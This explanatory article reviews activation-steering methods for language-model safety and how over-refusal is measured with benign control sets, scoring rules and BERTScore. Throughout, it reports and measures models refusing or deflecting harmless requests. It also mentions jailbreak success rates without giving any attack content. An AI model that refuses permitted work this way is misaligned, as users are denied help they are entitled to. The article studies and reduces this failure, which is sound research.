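Here Δ is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes how to choose Δ so that it produces a vector close to zero for benign prompts and the refusal vector r for harmful ones. The method first collects activations from benign prompts and finds the directions in which they have almost no component, known as their null space. It restricts Δ to act only on those directions, then fits it to map activations from harmful prompts as close as possible to r.

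Suppose activations have two entries. Benign ones look like (3, 0) or (5, 0), a typical harmful one is (4, 2), and the refusal vector r is (−1, 2). A suitable Δ multiplies r by half the activation's second entry. This gives r for (4, 2) and zero for (3, 0) and (5, 0), so steering leaves the benign activations unchanged however large the strength α is.

A benign prompt with an unusual activation isn't protected in this way. An activation of (4, 1), for example, would get half of the refusal vector, and doubling α would double that amount. Real benign activations also vary a little in nearly every direction, so Δh is only approximately zero and the remainder grows with strength. The AlphaSteer paper reports that benign activations generally stayed in place as strength increased. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a rival method that scales steering separately for each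 token, and compares it with AlphaSteer over a range of strengths. AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off involving MMLU accuracy on all three models tested, and its losses were largest on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Energy-based steering, from Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, goes further by letting both the size and the direction of the edit depend on the activation. The researchers collected activations from good outcomes, meaning helpful answers to benign prompts and refusals of harmful ones, and from bad outcomes, meaning the reverse. They trained a small network to give the good activations a low number, called energy, and the bad ones a high number. At each token, the method nudges the activation in the direction that lowers its energy fastest:

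h′ = h − η∇E(h)

E is the energy, ∇E(h) is the direction and steepness of its fastest increase, and η is the steering strength. Where the energy is low and flat, as it should be for ordinary questions, ∇E(h) is close to zero, so the activation hardly moves.

*OPIUM* (2026) repairs the steering vector itself. It searches for a new vector that matches the original's effect on prompts where steering works well and imitates a safer reference on prompts where the original causes trouble. For a refusal vector, the trouble would be refusals of benign prompts. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than with ordinary steering or with removing a direction.

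### What selective steering achieved

The table gives results before and after steering. The prompt sets differ between papers, so only the changes within a row are informative. The AlphaSteer row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested the method as a rival to their own.

| Method and model | Harmful prompts not refused | Borderline prompts refused | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCANS, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% → 6.5% | 58.0% → 9.2% | MMLU 47.2% → 40.5% |
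| SCANS, Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.5% → 2.5% | 34.4% → 7.2% | MMLU 53.6% → 53.0% |
| Energy-based, Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.6% → 2.5% | 85.2% → 21.6% | MMLU 47.6% → 47.6% |
| Energy-based, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% → 9.4% | 42.7% → 17.4% | MMLU 68.1% → 68.1% |
| AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% → 11.1% | 42.7% → 22.7% | MMLU 68.1% → 66.7% |
| ALTSTEER, Llama 3.1 8B | 7% → 8% | 6.4% → 6.4% | GSM8K 74.6% → 74.3% |
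| ALTSTEER, Qwen2.5 7B | 5% → 7% | 3.2% → 4.8% | GSM8K 82.9% → 83.2% |

In most of these rows, steering reduced over-refusal or left it unchanged, and safety changed little. The unsteered models already refused most of the harmful prompts, so the rows don't show that steering can greatly reduce harm without side effects.

The AlphaSteer row is odd because a method that barely changes benign activations should leave refusals of benign prompts about where they were, yet they fell by 20 points. Refusals of harmful prompts, which AlphaSteer is meant to increase, didn't increase. Jiang and colleagues may have adapted the method to reduce over-refusal, in which case the row is little evidence of how the original performs. *AlphaSteer* reports that the method induced refusals across a wide range of jailbreak attacks better than earlier activation steering did.

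The best evidence that selective steering can reduce harm with few side effects comes from Jiang and colleagues' tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On Llama 3.1 8B, energy-based steering lowered the success rate of attacks from 67.5% to 20.7% on one set, from 65.4% to 28.9% on another and from 53.3% to 37.2% on a third. On a fourth, the rate hardly changed, from 22.3% to 21.9%. Compliance with XSTest's benign prompts rose from 94.0% to 97.6%, and MMLU accuracy did not change.

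In the main comparison by Jiang and colleagues, steering left MMLU accuracy unchanged to one decimal place on all five models. This could happen if the edits on exam questions were too small to change any answers. When they instead trained the energy network on prompts more like the test prompts, MMLU fell by 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B, so the method doesn't always preserve general ability. An independent replication would make the main result more convincing.

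### Trigger mistakes

When steering is selective, many of its side effects depend on how often the trigger misclassifies prompts. Cao and colleagues show this by varying SCANS's threshold on Llama 2 7B Chat. At 0.75, the model refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 93.5% of its unsafe ones. Raising the threshold to 0.80 made SCANS classify more prompts as benign, which cut refusals of safe prompts to 3.6% but also cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 71.0%. At 0.60, the model refused every unsafe prompt and 65.2% of the safe ones, more than the 58.0% it refused without steering. Cao and colleagues give this sweep as their reason for choosing 0.75. The sweep used the same test sets as their main results, so those results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

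A trigger can also fail on plainly harmless prompts. Kwon and colleagues tested conditional activation steering (CAST), an earlier method whose trigger uses a threshold at a single layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger misclassified many mathematics questions as harmful, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. Compliance with XSTest's borderline but benign prompts fell only from 93.6% to 87.6%, so testing on such prompts alone would have missed most of the damage. With SafeSwitch, which uses a trained detector, GSM8K accuracy was 73.8%, but compliance on XSTest fell to 78.8%.

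How researchers set up a trigger can matter more than which method they use. Two groups got very different results with CAST, a method neither had developed. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 31.8% to 1.4%. Jiang and colleagues started from the same 31.8% and reported 30.6%.

Kwon and colleagues measured how often ALTSTEER's trigger makes mistakes. On Llama 3.1 8B, 95.9% of the prompts that set it off were harmful, and it caught 76.5% of all harmful prompts. Using only the last layer would have caught 88.8%, but with more false alarms. They preferred the version with fewer false alarms because most requests to a deployed model are benign. On Qwen2.5, a trigger based on a single middle layer went off for nearly every prompt, so steering was no longer selective.

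The 95.9% figure depends on the test set, about 39% of which was harmful. It implies that the trigger went off for roughly 2% of benign prompts. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 prompts the trigger would steer about 77 harmful ones and about 2,100 benign ones. The harm from these mistakes depends on how steering changes a benign reply. A strong refusal vector could turn many of the benign replies into refusals, while a weaker one might leave most of them usable.

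Steering can do harm even when it is applied to the right prompts. ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful prompts that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%, as intended. But the share of those replies that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%, so replies with an unsafe alternative went from about 2% of all replies to harmful prompts to about 13%. Some of those prompts might have got an unsafe reply anyway, so the overall unsafe rate may have risen by less. Adding only the vector for alternatives, without the one for refusal, raised the unsafe share of replies offering an alternative to 24.9%.

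## How do benign control sets reveal over-refusal?

Some benign control sets consist of ordinary requests, such as "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." Others consist of borderline prompts, which are just as harmless but share words or themes with dangerous requests.

Borderline prompts and ordinary tasks can each reveal damage that the other misses. Testing CAST on borderline prompts alone would have missed most of the damage it did to school arithmetic. In the opposite case, *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made Qwen2.5 7B safer by adding specially trained copies of components in three of its layers. The model's score on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 76.7% to 79.0%, but the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 96.4% to 82.0%.

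### Ordinary requests

Researchers often take benign requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used it to test small models given safety training at different points in their development. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

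One of their tests shows why the first two classes are worth separating. It used SafeBeam, a decoding method that discards the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a marker for harmful content. With SafeBeam, models that had received the safety training earlier refused slightly more requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

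Refusals of ordinary requests are usually rare, so a small control set can miss an increase. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A test with 200 prompts will probably show at most one refusal after steering, but the increase would affect many people if most of the model's traffic is ordinary requests.

Measuring the probability of a refusal can reveal a change before any refusal appears. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a mixture of Alpaca instructions and refusals of harmful requests, and tracked the total probability it gave to a list of refusal responses. Even for an ordinary prompt about hurricanes, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although a model that always chooses the most likely token could still have answered the question every time.

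Programming and arithmetic problems also serve as ordinary requests. Their usual scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a lower score can come from either over-refusal or lost ability. To tell which, researchers have to search the replies for refusals, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Phi-3 Mini.

### Borderline prompts and unsafe contrasts

XSTest, which many of the steering studies described so far use, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that experts checked. It also has 200 unsafe contrast prompts, which keep much of a safe prompt's wording but change what makes it safe. For example, a question about killing a Python process might have a counterpart about killing a person.

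Without the unsafe contrast prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Because the safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording, it is also hard for a model to do well by reacting to single words. Refusing every prompt that contains "kill" will lead to failures on the safe prompts, while ignoring the word may lead to failures on the unsafe ones.

*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which results from safe prompts alone would have been badly misleading. SelfCD, a decoding method that makes tokens typical of refusals less likely, reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from five to two on 32 safe XSTest prompts. But it also increased the number of harmful answers from none to 13 on 32 unsafe ones.

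Writing prompts by hand is slow, and the other main sets rely more on automation:

- OKTest has a few hundred safe questions built around words that sound dangerous.
- PHTest has about 3,000 prompts that a program generated to look harmful. Its designers labelled the controversial ones separately.
- OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts. Language models turned harmful requests into harmless ones that resemble them, and other models screened the results. A subset called Hard-1K contains roughly 1,000 difficult prompts, and 600 harmful prompts serve as a check on models that answer everything.
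- FalseReject has about 16,000 machine-written prompts with suggested answers, mainly for training, and a smaller test set that people checked.

Researchers score these sets differently. XSTest distinguishes full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, but many later studies report a single refusal rate. Some calculate it by searching responses for stock refusal phrases, others by using a judge model.

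### How the scoring rule changes the result

Phrase matching can misclassify a good answer as a refusal. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an expression such as "sorry", "cannot" or "can't". That rule would classify "If you can't close the program normally, type kill 4312" as a refusal. A rule that checks only the opening words would avoid this error but would miss cases where the model starts to answer and then declines.

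Partial refusals cause a different problem, because someone has to decide whether to count each one as a refusal or an answer. Suppose a novelist asks how a con artist in a story would win a victim's trust. The model might describe the character's charm and patience but decline to explain the fraud. This could be a useful answer or a failure, depending on what the novelist needed.

Sun and colleagues reported the three classes separately for OR-Bench's Hard-1K prompts, comparing the original model with UpSafe°C and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same safety data.

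| Version | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

UpSafe°C raised over-refusal by 3.9 percentage points when only full refusals are counted, and by 11.4 points, from 28.4% to 39.8%, when partial refusals are included. Its full-refusal rate is almost 10 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but the gap shrinks to about one point when partial refusals are included.

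Many of the partial refusals appear to have contained substantial text, since their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 2,787 for full compliance and 48 for full refusals. Sun and colleagues point out that a long reply isn't necessarily useful, and it may avoid the question throughout. Someone would have to read the partial refusals to decide which of the two increases better describes the loss of usefulness.

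Whether partial refusals were counted mattered less on 1,000 easier prompts from MORBench, another over-refusal set. Full refusals rose from 2.9% to 5.9% with UpSafe°C and to 12.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Including partial refusals changes these figures to 3.5%, 9.5% and 12.4%, so UpSafe°C still refused less often than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

A model can also leave a request unanswered without refusing it. Miao and colleagues found such replies when they studied how expressions of distress affect a model. They took requests from XSTest, OR-Bench and other sets and made two versions of each, one starting with a distressed sentence, such as "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words," and the other with a calm sentence. On benign requests, distress raised the average refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3% to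 22.9% for Qwen3-8B.

Miao and colleagues sorted replies to 128 benign requests into direct answers, empathetic answers, empathetic deflections and refusals. They used the deflection class to count replies that comforted the user but ignored the task. Direct and empathetic answers both count as answering the request.

They then applied their steering method, EmoRSS, which estimates how distress changes the activations of features related to refusal and subtracts a multiple of that change just before the model begins its reply. The table shows the effect under both ways of counting, with refusal counts calculated from the published percentages.

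| Model | Refusals, before → after | Unanswered requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 → 10 | 30 → 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 → 10 | 18 → 9 |

On Llama, the refusal count fell by 60%, but the number of unanswered requests fell by only 47%. At least six of the 16 requests that remained unanswered did not count as refusals, so the refusal rate alone would have overstated the improvement.

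The Qwen results include 27 refusals but only 18 unanswered requests, even though every refusal leaves a request unanswered. The two labelling methods must therefore have disagreed about at least nine replies. Both counts show that EmoRSS helped, but the disagreement makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

On Qwen, the improvement came with a rise in compliance with harmful requests, from 0.5% to 2.1%, and a drop in accuracy on the MMLU exam, from 65.0% to 61.5%. Neither happened on Llama. On both models, some replies that had acknowledged the user's distress became direct answers that didn't, which a user in distress might not consider an improvement.

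A broken model can have a very low refusal rate, just as it can have a very low unsafe rate. Miao and colleagues tried a version of EmoRSS that did not confine the edit to refusal-related features. With this version, Llama refused only 1.6% of the benign requests, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what guessing would give. Checking whether replies answer the question helps evaluators avoid mistaking a broken model for an improved one.

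### Steering to reduce over-refusal

Benign control sets can also measure how well steering meant to reduce refusals works. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five such methods on four open chat models with two to eight billion parameters. It used PHTest prompts to build the steering vectors, then evaluated them on other PHTest prompts and on OR-Bench's hard subset. Any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as compliance.

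The methods differ in how they find the direction that leads from refusing to answering:

- Difference-in-means is the basic subtraction of averages, here desired replies minus refusals.
- A linear probe trains a classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights as the vector.
- A supervised steering vector (SSV) comes from training the vector itself to make the desired replies more likely.
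- ReFT-r1 combines the probe's objective with SSV's.
- Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones. It subtracts some of the overlap from the first direction and then removes what is left from the model's activations.

Goyal and Daumé looked for three kinds of side effect. Their general check covers fluency, MMLU and school arithmetic. The control check tests whether the model still responds safely to plainly harmful requests, and the robustness check tests whether it does so when the prompts are adversarial. They measured fluency by the perplexity of replies to Alpaca instructions instead of borderline prompts, where a stock refusal could get a misleadingly good score.

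The table gives the unsteered results and the range of changes, in percentage points, across the five methods. Llama Guard 2 classified the replies to harmful requests.

| Model | PHTest prompts answered | Change | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Change | Safe replies to harmful requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | +4 to +10 | 43% | −21 to +57 | 97% | −10 to +1 |
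| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | +4 to +10 | 52% | −2 to +38 | 88% | −3 to +5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | +16 to +32 | 64% | +2 to +31 | 95% | −8 to +1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% | +9 to +18 | 35% | +15 to +20 | 92% | +4 |

Four of the five methods reduced over-refusal on every model and both sets. The exception, SSV, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 43% to 22%, while partial orthogonalisation raised it to 100%. Phrase matching would also count nonsense as compliance, but this model's perplexity and exam scores barely changed, so the gain is probably real.

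In the general check, most changes were small enough to be due to chance. SSV again did worst. On Qwen, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and arithmetic accuracy from 19% to 2%, and raised perplexity from 3.8 to 16.0.

Safety on plainly harmful requests was also mostly preserved, with losses of 7 to 10 points in four of the 20 combinations. This is partly because, for the methods with an adjustable strength, Goyal and Daumé chose the setting with the largest gap between compliance on borderline prompts and compliance on harmful ones, which rules out settings that make the model answer everything. But safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points.

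### Who decides that a prompt is benign?

People can disagree about whether a model should answer a prompt. Lu and colleagues use "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" as an example of a harmful request. It could be about murder, but a manager might ask it about dismissing staff. Labels can also depend on context that the prompt doesn't supply. In one *EmoRSS* example, a request for a story about a character who uses heroin followed a statement of powerful anxiety, and Qwen3-8B refused and suggested seeking help. Miao and colleagues count this as over-refusal, but some people would want a model to be careful there.

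Mislabeled prompts can make correct refusals look like over-refusal. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts labeled benign actually deserve a refusal, and steering makes the model refuse all 30. The measured over-refusal rate rises by three percentage points, although the model has refused no additional legitimate requests. This rise is nearly as large as the increase in full refusals with UpSafe°C.

Comparing refusal rates on the same benign prompts before and after steering cancels many labelling errors. If a model refuses a wrongly labelled prompt both times, the prompt adds equally to both rates. Labelling errors therefore affect the comparison only on prompts where the model's decision changed. Researchers can have several people relabel those prompts and report the result with and without the disputed ones, which takes much less work than checking the whole set.

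Machine-written prompts may also share the habits of the model that wrote them and sound unlike anything a user would type, and automatic screening can let mistakes through. Anonto and colleagues built the ParaGuard set by rewriting 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench, PHTest and a third source five times each. They kept a rewrite only if one model rated its meaning as similar to the original's and three others gave it a moderate risk score. They describe no human check, so some rewrites may have changed the original request or made it harmful.

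Larger control sets measure refusal rates more precisely. With 250 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 6% has a margin of error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is half as large. A sensible compromise is to use a large machine-written set to detect small changes and a hand-written set to check that those changes aren't specific to machine-written text.

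### Easy prompts and familiar prompts

Small open models already answer most of XSTest's safe prompts. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported that unsteered Llama 3.1 8B refused only 6% of them. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, the same model refused 16% of PHTest prompts and 57% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Its over-refusal rate depends so much on the prompts that a figure means little unless the prompt set is named. These results do not show how often the largest commercial models over-refuse, though their developers publish their own refusal rates.

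A nearly perfect starting score, often called saturation, limits what a control set can show about methods that reduce over-refusal. On PHTest, Llama 3.1 8B could improve by at most 16 points, and all five methods improved it by between 4 and 10. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the same methods differed by up to 78 points.

Saturation is less of a problem for detecting harm from safety steering, since a model that answers 96% of prompts can still get much worse. But easy prompts can understate the harm, because a model may become more cautious without refusing them. With UpSafe°C, full compliance fell by 6 points on MORBench and by 11 on the harder OR-Bench prompts. Hard subsets are the best remedy, although their refusal rates are not estimates of what ordinary users would experience.

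Conversely, a score that is already too low to fall can hide damage completely. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment, Gemma 2 2B scored zero on school arithmetic, mainly because its answers didn't follow the required format, so no steering method could have lowered its score. Goyal and Daumé therefore regraded the answers with looser formatting rules and found that steered and unsteered models performed about equally well.

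Models may also do well on a set because they have trained on it. Lu and colleagues used XSTest's 250 safe prompts to teach models to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, and XSTest is also one of their five tests of over-refusal. A better XSTest score could come from familiarity with those prompts, so the other four tests are stronger evidence. Unintentional leakage is harder to trace. XSTest has been public since 2023, so newer models' training data may include its prompts or discussions of them.

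A good defence against deliberate leakage is to test on a different set from the one used for training, as Goyal and Daumé did with OR-Bench. With SSV, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose by four points on PHTest, the source of the steering vector, but fell by 21 on OR-Bench. Miao and colleagues took a similar precaution with wording, reserving a quarter of their distress sentences for the test and using none of these to build or tune EmoRSS. Freshly written prompts that researchers keep private work better against accidental leakage.

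### Refusals that depend on the wording

A model may answer a question but refuse it when it is reworded. Two models with equal refusal rates can therefore differ in how predictable their refusals are. One might refuse every question about poisons, while the other refuses many harmless questions only when they are phrased in certain ways.

Anonto and colleagues built ParaGuard to study this. For each refused prompt, they find the five accepted prompts closest in meaning and compare each of them with the refused one. The comparison gives a confusion score:

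confusion = 0.4 × difference in tokens + 0.1 × difference in token probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity

Anonto and colleagues average the score over the five neighbours and report a confusion rate, the share of refused prompts whose average is at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of ParaGuard, but the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen3. They take this as evidence that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent.

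The hundredfold difference in rates reflects only a modest difference in confusion scores. Mistral's mean score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, each with a standard deviation of less than 0.04. The rates differ so much because the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's mean but more than two standard deviations above Qwen's.

The score also measures inconsistency only indirectly. It rises when a refused prompt differs more from its accepted neighbours in tokens or perplexity, and those neighbours need not be rewrites of the same original. So a confusion rate of 40.9% doesn't mean that Mistral accepted another version of 40.9% of the prompts it refused. A simpler statistic would be the share of original prompts for which a model answers some versions and refuses others.

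The distress experiment shows more directly that wording matters, because both prompts in each pair make exactly the same request. Adding a sentence that expressed distress more than tripled Qwen3-8B's average refusal rate. Most questions in XSTest and similar sets lack such context, so these sets may underestimate over-refusal among upset users.

A control set can measure the average effect of steering even if small changes in wording affect whether the model refuses. Over hundreds of prompts, many of these wording effects balance out, as long as researchers use the same prompts before and after steering. But the average doesn't show how reliably the model answers an individual user's question. Including several phrasings of each request would measure both the average effect and reliability.

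### Other languages and longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from single questions in English. Goyal and Daumé used only English data, and Sun and colleagues used only the English part of MORBench. A steering vector built from English examples may have a different effect in Hindi or Arabic, and an English control set can't detect the difference.

The obvious remedy is to run the other parts of a multilingual set. Translating XSTest is less reliable because many of its prompts depend on an English word with both a violent and a harmless meaning. If another language uses separate words for killing a person and stopping a program, the translated question is no longer borderline. Native speakers would have to write new prompts around ambiguous words in their own language.

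Longer tasks give a model more chances to refuse. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2% of the steps in a harmless task and each refusal ends the task. If the steps are independent, a 20-step task fails 33% of the time. A control set of single questions would show only the 2% refusal rate.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that search for information in several steps before they answer. Models with a search tool produced harmful output up to twice as often as those without one, which gives developers a reason to steer such systems towards caution. To measure usefulness, Zhan and colleagues checked whether final answers to general-knowledge questions matched the reference answers. As with arithmetic problems, this measure does not distinguish a refusal from a mistake. General-knowledge questions also rarely sound dangerous, so they are a control set of ordinary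 requests. A borderline set might include a request to research the history of a poison for a museum display, and researchers could record whether the model finished the task and, if not, at which step it refused.

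## Can BERTScore stand in for response quality?

A refusal rate shows whether a steered model still answers benign prompts, but not whether its answers are as good as before. Some researchers try to measure that with BERTScore, a quick, automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference text. But a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one, and two good answers to the same question can look quite different.

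### How the score works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced BERTScore and named it after BERT, a language model from Google. BERT gives each token a contextual embedding, which depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has different embeddings in "river bank" and "bank loan". For English text, Zhang and colleagues recommend a related model, RoBERTa-large.

The model processes the reference and the candidate (the text under test) separately. The software then calculates the cosine similarity between every token in one and every token in the other, and keeps the best match for each token. Precision is the average best match over the candidate's tokens, and recall is the average over the reference's tokens:

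precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

recall = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the token embeddings of the reference, and y₁ to yₘ are those of the candidate. Most papers report F1 as the BERTScore.

Suppose the reference is "take two tablets" and a model writes "take ten tablets". The best-match similarities might be 0.98 for "take", 0.85 for "ten" with "two", and 0.98 for "tablets". Precision, recall and F1 are then all about 0.94, although the advice is five times the right dose. "Ten" and "two" match well because they occur in the same kinds of sentences. In a 60-token answer where the other 59 tokens match perfectly, the score would be 0.9975 despite the same mistake.

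Precision and recall differ when one text contains more than the other. If the reference is "take two tablets with food" and the candidate stops after "tablets", every word in the candidate has a close match in the reference, so precision is high. Recall is lower because "with" and "food" have no close match in the candidate.

BERTScore has an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. Each token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If "take" and "tablets" each appear in half of the reference texts and "two" appears in one in 50, then "take" and "tablets" each get a weight of 0.69 and "two" gets 3.91. Recall in the tablets example then falls from 0.94 to 0.88. If "two" were the common word and the others were rare, recall would rise to 0.97. The weighting therefore helps only when the crucial word is also rare.

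Raw scores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, using a baseline b that they estimate from a million random pairs of sentences:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 would lower the tablets example's score from 0.94 to 0.68. Rescaling spreads the scores out but doesn't change their order, so the text with the wrong dose would still score higher than any candidate it outscored before.

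### What Zhang and colleagues designed it for

BLEU, the usual measure of machine translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, so it can miss paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", it scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore was designed to address this weakness and can match "foreign" with "imported".

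Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. For individual translations from German into English, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.550, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs a measure puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Leaving ties aside, BERTScore put about 78% of pairs in the same order as people did, and BLEU about 71%. For the average quality of whole translation systems, BLEU also did well, with an ordinary correlation of 0.971 against 0.999 for BERTScore.

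In the captioning results, BERTScore's agreement with human ratings depended heavily on whether it was computed as recall, F1 or precision. Across 12 systems, the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones had a correlation of 0.888 with recall, 0.322 with F1 and −0.105 with precision.

Another test used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones better than BLEU, at 0.685 against 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it still rated a false paraphrase above a true one nearly a third of the time.

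In translation and captioning, people supply the references, and a good candidate has to convey much the same content. This is often not true of chatbot responses, since two good answers to "What should I cook tonight?" might suggest dishes with no ingredients in common.

### Wrong facts and reversed meanings

An appendix to the original BERTScore paper lists translations for which BERTScore did not match human judgments. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to the reference, with 1 as the most similar.

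| Reference | Translation | Rank from people | Rank from BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge of the German language | Lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 |
| Hungary closed its border on Monday night | Hungary closed it in the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 |
| A man of about 5ft 11in | A man of about 1.80 metres | 124 | 551 |
| The majority of staff are men | The men predominate among the staff | 77 | 525 |

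(The sentences in the table are shortened.) The first two translations contain factual errors that BERTScore hardly penalised, while the last two are acceptable rewordings that it ranked near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases because the rankings differed so much, so the cases show the kinds of mistakes BERTScore can make but not how often it makes them.

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested reversed sentiment more systematically. They took 100 restaurant reviews and changed one word in each, either harmlessly or in a way that reversed the sentiment. The average BERTScores for the two kinds of change differed by at most three points on a 100-point scale. Changing "Their pizza is the best" to "Their pizza is the worst" gave a score of 0.86, while changing "thin crusted" to "thin layer" gave 0.90. Saadany and Orăsan attribute this to opposites such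 as "great" and "terrible" having similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts.

They also scored machine translations of real tweets. Among tweets originally in English, BERTScore fell on average as the errors in sentiment got worse, but individual scores were much less reliable. A translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" scored 0.89, while one that turned "Sweetie like clouds" into "My love is like clouds" scored 0.52, although it kept the feeling of the original.

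BERTScore can also fail to detect missing text. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in controlled ways and checked whether the scores fell. BERTScore passed most of their tests, but its F1 did not fall when they cut more and more words from the end of news summaries. Recall dropped, but precision rose enough to cancel the drop, probably because summaries of the same article overlap most in their opening sentences. F1 did fall when they cut single-sentence translations, whose references were almost identical to the texts. They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight.

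To pass these tests, the average score only had to fall as the damage increased. "Take ten tablets" would pass by that rule, since 0.94 is below 1. The size of the drop also matters, because readers consider some mistakes more serious than others.

Professional translation raters often account for the severity of errors by deducting five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared BERTScore with such ratings on four sets of translations. The Kendall correlations were between 0.063 and 0.228, so BERTScore ordered only 53% to 61% of pairs, excluding ties, as the raters did. Xu and colleagues trained another measure on artificial errors of different severity. It did better on all four sets, but its correlations were still only 0.108 to 0.273. Automatic measures in general seem to be poor at detecting fine differences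 in quality between single translations.

A measure can also correlate fairly well with human ratings and still score too high. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested whether simplified legal sentences kept their meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings among the measures tested, yet its score was above the human rating in 82% of cases. A developer who accepted every simplification above a fixed score could let through many that a person would reject.

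### Tests on open-ended answers

BERTScore agrees with other ratings of response quality better in some tests than in others. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that BERTScore agreed well with human ratings on one of three datasets, WikiEval, and poorly on the other two. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a test of story continuation, BERTScore and a panel of three judge models ranked 32 system configurations fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The judges' average scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39 out of 10, while BERTScore on the same scale ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08.

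This narrow range doesn't harm a ranking, but it makes a single score easy to misread. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which used Greek school examinations, reports a completely wrong mathematics answer that got a BERTScore of 0.70 but zero from a judge model with a marking guide. Average BERTScores in that study all lay between 64% and 71%. Llama-8B averaged 65.7% on one of the two examinations, compared with 30.8% from the judge, and Gemma-4-26B averaged 69.4% on the other, compared with 83.5% from the judge.

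The most detailed test comes from Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*. They asked five open models 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, with a limit of 50 words per answer. They compared each answer with the replies people had posted and kept the BERTScore of the best-matching reply. The models' average F1 was between 85.3% and 86.6%. When they instead compared each answer with replies to a different question, the average was still 84.25%.

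They also found that answer length explained most of the apparent differences between models. BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest average answer (12 words) to the longest (33 words). The largest gap between two models had an effect size of 0.63 (the average difference divided by its standard deviation). Adjusting for answer length reduced the largest effect size to 0.09. Steering often changes how much a model writes, so a change in BERTScore after steering may also be due to length.

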